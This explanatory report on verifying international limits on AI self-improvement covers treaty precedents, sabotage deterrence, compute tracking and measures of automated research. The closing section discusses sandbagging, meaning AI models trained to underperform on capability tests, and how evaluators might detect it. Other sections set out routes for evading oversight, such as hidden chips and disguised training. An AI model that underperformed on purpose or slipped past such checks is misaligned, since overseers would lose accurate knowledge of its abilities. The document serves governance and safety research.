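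The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer in this respect because it applies the same ban to all its members. The United States and Russia both had large stockpiles and destroyed them in front of inspectors. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, and a ban on automated research would face a similar problem of definition. The convention solves this by banning toxic chemicals in general and permitting them for listed purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A treaty could likewise ban AI models that do AI research except for approved uses, and require developers to show that their own use is one of them.

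The convention's rule for surprise inspections is worth copying. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours, which makes it hard for a suspect's allies to block. But no member had used the procedure by 2025, perhaps because an accuser that found nothing would look foolish and risk an inspection in return.

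Chemical weapons were easier to give up than RSI would be, because modern armies had found them of limited use against well-equipped opponents and the great powers had better weapons. No leading country currently thinks that AI is of limited use or that it has a better alternative.

A ban with no inspectors can be violated for years, as the Biological Weapons Convention was. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

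Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections between 1995 and 2001, but the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and might expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Governments could raise nearly the same objections in talks on AI. Ho and colleagues cite the convention as a case where negotiations on verification failed.

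AI is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because frontier training needs a data centre with an enormous power supply, while a bioweapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building. How much this helps depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on large training runs resembles nuclear arms control because inspectors can count the equipment. A ban on letting models run AI research is more like the ban on bioweapons, because the building may be legal even when the work that people or models do inside it is not.

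The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four, and its trade measures get much of the credit. These eventually covered both the controlled chemicals and products containing them, so a country outside the treaty lost most of its export market. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. Trager and colleagues propose making certification a condition of access to AI markets, which would put similar pressure on outsiders.

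But scientists could check compliance with the ozone treaty by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced a large share of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Air sampling can't detect automated AI research. Trade measures like the treaty's would also be weaker for AI, because a chemical factory needs customers, whereas a developer can use a model for its own research without selling anything.

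### Responding to a breach

A country that breaks an agreement on RSI would first lose its chip supply. This penalty fits the offence, and the supplier states could impose it within days, but it works slowly against a country that already has many chips. Suppose a country would normally double its compute every year, and its suppliers cut it off completely. After six months it would have 71% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after a year it would have half. If a breakout takes six months, the country could finish it with most of the compute it had planned to have. A cut-off is therefore a good response to a gradual breach but not to a fast one, and it would hurt China less each year as Chinese chip production improves.

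Suppliers could improve on this by keeping the chips in data centres outside the customer's country and renting out the computing power. The host could then end a country's access immediately by closing its account, which isn't possible once the country owns the chips. Renting would suit small members reasonably well, but the United States and China would never accept it for their main supply.

Wider sanctions can hurt a country much more, but someone has to decide to impose them, and international bodies have a poor record of doing so. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect its ally Syria. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights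 in April 2021, eight years after it joined, but this penalty was too weak to deter a government willing to use nerve agent on its own population.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better rule for restoring sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. Surprise inspections for chemical weapons and the stricter version of certification follow the same design, in which the measure goes ahead unless enough countries agree to stop it.

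Snapback also showed the limits of automatic penalties. They remove the need for a vote, but countries still have to carry them out, and Russia and China declared the sanctions void and refused to apply them. In a dispute over RSI, the accused might well be one of the two countries whose participation matters most. If the accused were the United States, most of the supplier states would have to cut off the country they depend on for security.

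A member can legally leave the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice, if it explains why extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, which a member can give only after four years of membership. A longer notice period gives the other members more time to prepare, but a government that has decided to leave may start the forbidden work as soon as it gives notice, or before.

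What a departing member can take with it probably matters more than the notice period. North Korea made plutonium for its first bombs from spent fuel that IAEA inspectors had monitored until it expelled them in December 2002. An agreement on RSI could require a departing member to let inspectors stay for another year, return any models and chips it got through membership, and accept the trade limits that apply to non-members. Only the trade limits are fully within the remaining members' control.

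### Deterrence by sabotage

If institutions punish so slowly, countries might prefer to stop a dangerous project themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

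*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might make governments hold back their own developers. The paper adds that this kind of deterrence may be the default, since a state could have reason to attack whether it feared a rival's strategic advantage or a rival's loss of control over its AI.

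MAIM has advantages over a treaty. It needs no signature, ratification or trust, and it directly targets what a cheater hopes to gain. A successful cyberattack stops the forbidden training run, whereas a chip embargo lets it finish. MAIM may also be the only option in this section that could work next month.

MAIM's main weakness is intelligence gathering. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, which is harder than its inventors admit. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty large foreign AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies do very well, flagging 90% of the dangerous projects and only 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, about two in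 three attacks would hit a harmless project, and the victim would have a strong reason to retaliate.

RSI makes the problem worse because the dangerous step can be hard to see. A laboratory whose models run the research without people may look the same from outside as one where people still run it. Since there is no agreed definition of RSI, a government could honestly believe it was well short of a line that its rival thought it had crossed.

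Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and the comparison with nuclear deterrence looks shaky. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a visible attack after it has happened, while MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on its judgment of what a rival is about to achieve. A nuclear power also knows its missiles will do terrible damage, but a saboteur can't be sure that no copies of the model exist elsewhere.

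Recent experience with Iran supports the sceptics. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and months later inspectors still could not verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone. The attacks heavily damaged the facilities, but outsiders knew less about the programme afterwards than before. Sabotage may make inspection harder, because a country that expects an attack has good reason to hide what inspectors would need to see.

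In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designed a regime for it. They argue that the right stabilising measures could turn those threats into a working deterrent. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that there would be no threats of sabotage without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But it also means that most of MAIM's benefit comes from the stabilising measures, which look a lot like an agreement.

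Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could share control of off-switches for destabilising projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites a Cold War parallel, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The equivalent for AI would be a promise not to protect data centres from attack by burying or scattering them. So even deterrence between the superpowers rested partly on a treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

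### Putting the off-switch under international control

Some people want to combine MAIM with an international organisation that would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few monitored sites, far from cities. All AI research above a set amount of compute would have to happen there, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved. Countries could use the resulting models for approved purposes. The organisation could respond to a breach by cutting off access to the best models first, then to all advanced models, and finally to the compute.

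Members could also shut the organisation down. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could trigger a remote off-switch, so a few allies could not protect a cheating country. As a last resort, a single country could bomb the site, whose remote location would limit casualties. The institutional model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, in which six countries that had recently been at war put two war industries under a common authority with strong executive powers.

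This plan avoids several problems with the others. Countries would not have to guess what was happening in their rivals' data centres, because their rivals would have few of their own. They would also be under less pressure to automate their research faster than each other. But the plan would create the world's most valuable target for thieves and saboteurs. It would also give extraordinary power to the international civil servants who ran it, and the threat of a missile strike is a crude way to keep them in check.

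The difficulty with the 30% rule is deciding how to allocate votes. With one vote per country in a group of 15, five small members could switch off American compute, which the United States would surely refuse to accept. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would have had about 75% of them in early 2025, judging by known AI supercomputers. It could have used the switch alone, and no coalition without it could have reached 30%. A workable rule would need to fall between these two systems, probably with guaranteed seats for the two leading countries and a way for the other members to act against either.

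The comparison with the European Coal and Steel Community is also too optimistic. West Germany joined partly to escape Allied controls on its heavy industry, so it gained freedom by sharing authority, whereas the United States would be giving up a lead it still has. It might do so after a frightening accident, but by then it could be too late to design the organisation from scratch.

A register of who owns specialised AI chips would be a smaller step, useful under almost any of these plans. Trager and colleagues recommended exploring one in 2023, with a unique identifier for each piece of hardware. An inspectorate, a certifier, a suppliers' club and a shared off-switch would all need such a register. Governments could start it without agreeing on what to forbid.

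## Can limits on computing power be checked across borders?

Most proposals for limiting AI development would have inspectors check computing power, because no other major ingredient of AI is as easy to find and count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips. Computing operations can be counted, so a limit on them means the same thing in every country. Algorithms are much harder to control, because a researcher can carry the main idea across a border without writing it down.

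Checking is also easier because the few firms making advanced chips sell most of them to a few buyers. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Inspectors with access to those five companies could therefore check most of the world's stock, but the rest would be harder to check.

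No government independently checks compute yet. The EU has a compute threshold, and the United States had one until January 2025, but Ansari found that both relied on companies to report their own figures.

### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

The size of a training run determines which methods can detect it. An Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic can realistically deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Dividing the total operations in a run by that 100-day figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in that time. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network.

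| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs an industrial site that uses as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes. A run of 10^24, the upper limit in MIRI's draft, needs a few dozen servers, which could fit in an ordinary office building. A threshold of 10^26 is therefore far easier to check than one of 10^24, whichever is the better safety measure.

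These figures are more likely too high than too low. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier developers probably train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, the 10^26 run needs only about 12,000 chips and 16 megawatts. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer.

Each year, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. If compute needs keep falling threefold annually, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today will take fewer than 10,000 next year and about 360 in four years. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the upper limit they propose to have become more capable before the agreement takes effect. In the version published in July 2026, they still considered the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but conceded that new capabilities or methods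 could weaken it.

The parties can lower the threshold to keep up, but inspectors must then find ever smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposed agreements to see where this becomes impossible. It divides the task into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing ones, and checking that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking and monitoring to remain feasible as the threshold falls, though at a higher cost. Finding undeclared chips becomes impossible first, and the proposals cover it in less detail than monitoring.

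### Counting the chips

To keep a chip registry, governments would have to follow every advanced chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a named data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible today because the supply chain is so concentrated. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. China's own chips are a relatively small gap, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

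A registry shows where new chips went, but it can't locate the chips that companies sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

As new chips are sold, those sold before the registry began will make up a shrinking share of the world's stock. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5 times a year, and if the total stock grows equally fast, the older chips will make up only 16% of it after two years. But the number of chips a cheater needs doesn't depend on the size of the world's stock, and the 29,000 in the table are less than 0.2% of 20 million.

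Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how well outsiders can count chips now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts doubtful allegations, then scales up on the assumption that investigators detect roughly a quarter of the trade, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. An April 2025 estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, was lower, at 452,000, but its range overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's.

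The width of the range is a bigger problem for an inspector than its midpoint. If Beijing declared 290,000 smuggled chips, its figure would be consistent with foreign estimates, yet another 370,000 might exist, enough for a dozen simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. In one respect, though, inspection would be easier under an agreement than current smuggling suggests. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and Beijing has no reason to look for them. If it joined an agreement, it would have to find and declare them, and foreign governments could compare its declaration with their own evidence.

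Some of that evidence is public. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. A mismatch like this can't prove what was shipped, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

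An audit by a chip seller went less well. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia checked on Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even on Nvidia's account, its first check left more than a third of the chips unaccounted for, although it had its own sales records.

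Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which is generally legal. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A registry that records only a chip's location would therefore miss a lot, because the user may be in another country. Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers. Ansari considers this straightforward for a single provider, but a customer could split its work among several, so providers would have to share what they know.

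### What satellites can see

Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and convert this into electrical power. They estimate the number of chips by dividing that power by the amount each chip needs.

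Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was clearly impossible.

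The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. By August 2026, signs of motion in the cooling fans indicated that a third building was running. Using satellite images and company disclosures, Epoch AI put the campus at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks. If an agreement banned runs of that size, Horinger would be a high priority for inspection.

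On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better because they have their own satellites and informants, while Epoch relies mostly on public sources. But some data centres are hard for anyone to recognise. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

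Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts. By the arithmetic in the table, a 10-megawatt site could do a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A 10^26 FLOP run of the same length needs 40 megawatts, well above the detection threshold. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, then about 15 months from now the same capability will need less than 10 megawatts. A 10^24 FLOP run is already far below the threshold.

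Satellites also reveal little about what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review by two researchers at MIRI, rates visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible with less than a year of preparation, but warns that images probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Electricity data has a similar weakness, since climate simulations and financial models can also draw steady power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

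### Inspectors inside the data centre

Inspectors can learn much more inside a data centre than from outside it, and the simplest inspections need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

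Inspectors can count chips to confirm that the declared ones are there, but they also need to know how the owner is using them. One of the better ideas is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a finished model answering questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The owner could still run existing models but could not efficiently train a large one. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

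This approach works better for high compute thresholds than for low ones. A group of 128 chips would need about 60 years to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run by itself, but less than eight months for a 10^24 FLOP run. The approach also doesn't limit how people use finished models, including for AI research.

Software may be able to detect AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy, but their developers tested them on ordinary data centres whose owners had no reason to disguise the work. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who does disguise it.

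A complete shutdown is much easier to check than a partial limit, because inspectors can cut the power to a building and confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort for known sites when other checks leave doubts. But few governments would want to switch off the chips that run their hospitals' and companies' software.

### Repeating part of a training run

To let permitted training continue, inspectors need to check that a developer trained what it claims and nothing else. The best-known method comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and it has four steps:

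1. While a chip is working, its built-in software occasionally saves a copy or fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer must match each saved fingerprint to a transcript.
4. Inspectors repeat parts of the training from the transcript and check that they get the same weights.

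The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. If a forbidden run used a tenth of a developer's chips, a random sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one chip from the run. For the same chance, inspectors would need to sample 230 chips if the run used 1% of them, and about 2,300 if it used 0.1%. The size of the developer's fleet hardly affects these numbers, but the same run uses a smaller share of a larger fleet, so inspectors would need a larger sample.

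That exception makes low thresholds harder to verify. Inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with everything the chips could have done, a method that Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. Any unaccounted-for chip time could have gone into a secret run, so the inspectors' margin of error has to be smaller than the run they want to rule out.

| Data centre | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of 100 days' capacity that a 10^24 FLOP run needs |
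|---|---|---|
| 10-megawatt site | 7,100 | 4% |
| 40-megawatt site | 29,000 | 1% |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 | 0.4% |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest | about 1.2 million | 0.025% |

In principle, Colossus 2 could do 10^24 operations in a little over half an hour. A power meter could not detect half an hour of forbidden work in 100 days of legitimate work, so checking a limit this low requires an almost complete record of what every chip did. A 10^26 run would use about 2.5% of Colossus 2's computing over the same 100 days, which would be demanding to detect but more plausible.

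Repeating a calculation also raises a technical problem, because two runs of the same training rarely produce exactly the same numbers. *OVIG* (2026) addresses this in a commercial setting, where a customer pays another company to train a model. The company commits to a record of the training before anyone chooses which parts to check. A committee then repeats randomly selected parts and accepts differences within a limit published in advance. The company gets paid only if every selected part passes.

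Between rival states, secrecy is the harder problem, because repeating a training run requires the code, data and weights that developers most want to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford's Martin School, suggests building a neutral data centre that both sides construct and guard together. The developer's data centre would first issue a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match it if the data were changed. The data would later enter the neutral centre, where a program would check whether it matched the commitment and whether the work had followed the rules, and only the result would leave the building.

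Such a centre could be fairly small. To repeat 1% of the work of a site with 29,000 chips, it would need about 290 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, these would cost roughly $15 million before any special security. That cost is trivial, but securing the centre would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since each side would expect the other's best hackers to attack it.

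Shavit's design also relies on software inside the chips, and many chips already in use lack the security features to protect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes using a gateway device that both sides can trust to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The proposal is still a schematic design.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two companies' early work with real hardware. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting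 this technology, but published attacks are evidence the field has lacked. Both projects are still far from monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and a hostile operator.

### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could also count their own operations, report their location or stop working without a valid licence. Inspectors would then need to make fewer visits, and a chip anywhere could in principle report forbidden work. Ansari compares three designs.

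The cheapest design adapts the performance counters already in H100s. Engineers built these for debugging, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them. A second design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which blocks essential functions once a licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In the third design, a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. Nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down.

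Engineers could add the separate processor to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. New circuits inside the chip would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough of the world's chips had them. If work began now, the circuits would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^24.

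Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have good reason to fear that an American chip with a built-in monitor also contained a way to spy on China or disable the chip, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Monitoring devices outside the chip avoid much of this problem because they don't need cutting-edge manufacturing and the two sides could build them together.

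Ansari argues that governments should not insist on hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when somebody has opened them, and a chip's case could show tampering in the same way. This seems right for a chip that inspectors visit regularly, but they cannot check the seal on a missing chip.

### How long would it take to get ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself.

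The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Their study covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which corresponds to runs of about 10^25 FLOP or more, so their cautious optimism doesn't extend to a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

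Harack and colleagues assumed more difficult conditions, including that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and deploy.

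Scher and Thiergart sound less hopeful about the technology, writing that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still need years of research. But they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement with intrusive inspections could begin much sooner. The estimates of several months and of years conflict less than they seem to, because a working device might take months, but nobody knows how long it would take to make one that a hostile government couldn't fool.

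These studies all date from 2024 or 2025, and their timetables start when governments commit serious money and political effort. The 2026 pilots suggest a small part of the work has begun. If full RSI is only a year or two away, a first agreement would have to rely on inspectors, satellites, registries and informants, and the more elegant technology would come later, if at all.

### Can several weak checks make a strong one?

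A determined government could exploit a gap in each of these methods, but it would have to get past all of them to avoid detection. If four independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 76%. That would be enough to deter a cheater whose gain was twice the penalty, since the detection condition then requires about 67%.

The checks cover different weaknesses. A hidden site may escape a registry of new chips by using old ones, but it still needs electricity and staff. A developer that falsifies its training records may fool a sensor, but one of its engineers may still report it through a whistleblower programme. Harack and colleagues make the same point about the technical methods, which could run in parallel so that a flaw in one would not compromise another.

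But many of the checks aren't independent. Inspections, training logs and monitors inside chips all start from a list of known chips, so a chip missing from the list escapes all of them. False alarms also accumulate. If each of the four checks wrongly flags an innocent country 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The parties would need an agreed way to follow up a suspicion, such as a surprise inspection, before anyone imposed a penalty.

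More seriously, the methods for finding hidden sites all work less well on smaller sites, which use less power, need fewer chips and employ fewer people. If each employee had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, a staff of 100 would expose it 63% of the time, but a staff of 10 would do so less than 10% of the time. Adding more methods helps much less against a 290-chip site than against a 29,000-chip one, because the smaller site's size makes it harder to find with any of them.

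If both sides admit inspectors, the tools available in late 2026 look sufficient to check a limit of around 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^24. Starting the chip registry early would bring the lowest checkable limit closer to 10^24. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, a registry that starts a year late will have two and a half times as much to track down at the outset.

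## Can anyone verify that AI research is not being automated?

A cap on training applies to runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Automated research is harder to detect because a developer can do it on the same chips that serve its customers. Research agents mostly do *inference*, which means running a finished model. An agent fixing a bank's software uses power in much the same way as one fixing the code for training the next model, so methods that distinguish training from inference don't help. The next model still needs a training run that inspectors might notice, but by then the automated research behind it is finished.

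Companies also do this work with models deployed internally, before releasing them to the public. Anthropic describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, and none of this requires anyone outside the company.

The results of AI research are small and easy to copy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte each, and network monitoring could detect that much data leaving. A page explaining a better training method takes up only about three kilobytes, and a researcher can memorize the idea and take it elsewhere. Once researchers know a method, a government cannot remove that knowledge the way it can destroy a banned missile or delete a banned model.

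Automated research leaves better records than human research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI agents produce extensive logs and that companies can monitor them continuously, which few people would accept for themselves. An inspector could therefore learn more about an agent's work than about any human researcher's, but the developer keeps the logs and would have to provide complete and accurate copies.

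### What could an agreement measure?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI research is automated and how that affects progress and oversight. They intend the measures to inform companies and governments, which is easier than detecting cheating. They concede that companies would collect most of the data and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The United States does not require companies to disclose most of this information, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that published recommendations on automated AI research in 2026.

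*The share of compute given to research agents* looks like the natural equivalent of a training cap. Companies already track their compute closely, so the main work is sorting it into categories. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a rule of this kind. A developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

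Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from the 25% reserved for safety research. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited every competitor. The project admits that publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of it.

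The 70% is also open to abuse. An outside firm could use a developer's model to generate training data and sell the data back, and the developer would record this as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. That would prevent the obvious abuse, but a friendly customer could still run research agents and pass a few good ideas to the developer.

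Even a developer that honestly kept to 5% could do a lot with it. If the developer has a million chips and each agent takes up a whole one, 5% is enough for 50,000 agents working around the clock. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 5% in two years will equal 31% of its compute today. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering the permitted share or set an absolute limit instead.

*The share of code or experiments that no human reviews* comes closer to what people fear, but a developer can reduce it to zero by having employees approve everything. If 1,000 employees had to approve 100,000 changes a day, each would have less than five minutes per change, even if they did nothing else for eight hours. The developer could still truthfully report that people had reviewed all of its code.

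Something close to automated AI research is already happening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August. Under Anthropic's definition, a human supervises and approves such work but need not understand it. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

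The best-known attempt at a red line came in 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, declared that no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless if people don't understand what they are approving, so a developer could follow the wording without anyone really being in control.

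They would test the people instead. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. They must know the design thoroughly but need not explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If they fail, work that depends on the change stops until they pass. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release models and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

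Testing whether employees understand the work seems the best of the ideas for measuring human control, because the easiest way to pass is to understand it. It would also slow research down to roughly the speed at which people can learn. Employees could cram from an AI-written summary, but they would then at least know enough to object. The bigger drawback for a treaty is that examiners would learn how training recipes work by asking about them.

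Any measure of the share of work done by AI also becomes less informative as the share approaches 100%. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 95% of the work at unlimited speed, the remaining human work limits the speed-up to 20 times, and at 99% the limit is 100 times. An auditor could easily mistake a rise of four percentage points for noise, yet it would make research up to five times faster.

Measuring *the rate of capability gain* does not require knowing how the research was done. Evaluators would run the same tests on each new model, including unreleased ones, and the agreement would limit how fast the scores could rise. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined index that includes some private tests. A developer might train its models to underperform. To detect this, evaluators could fine-tune a model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and AI auditors could search the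 developer's records for signs that it trained models to underperform.

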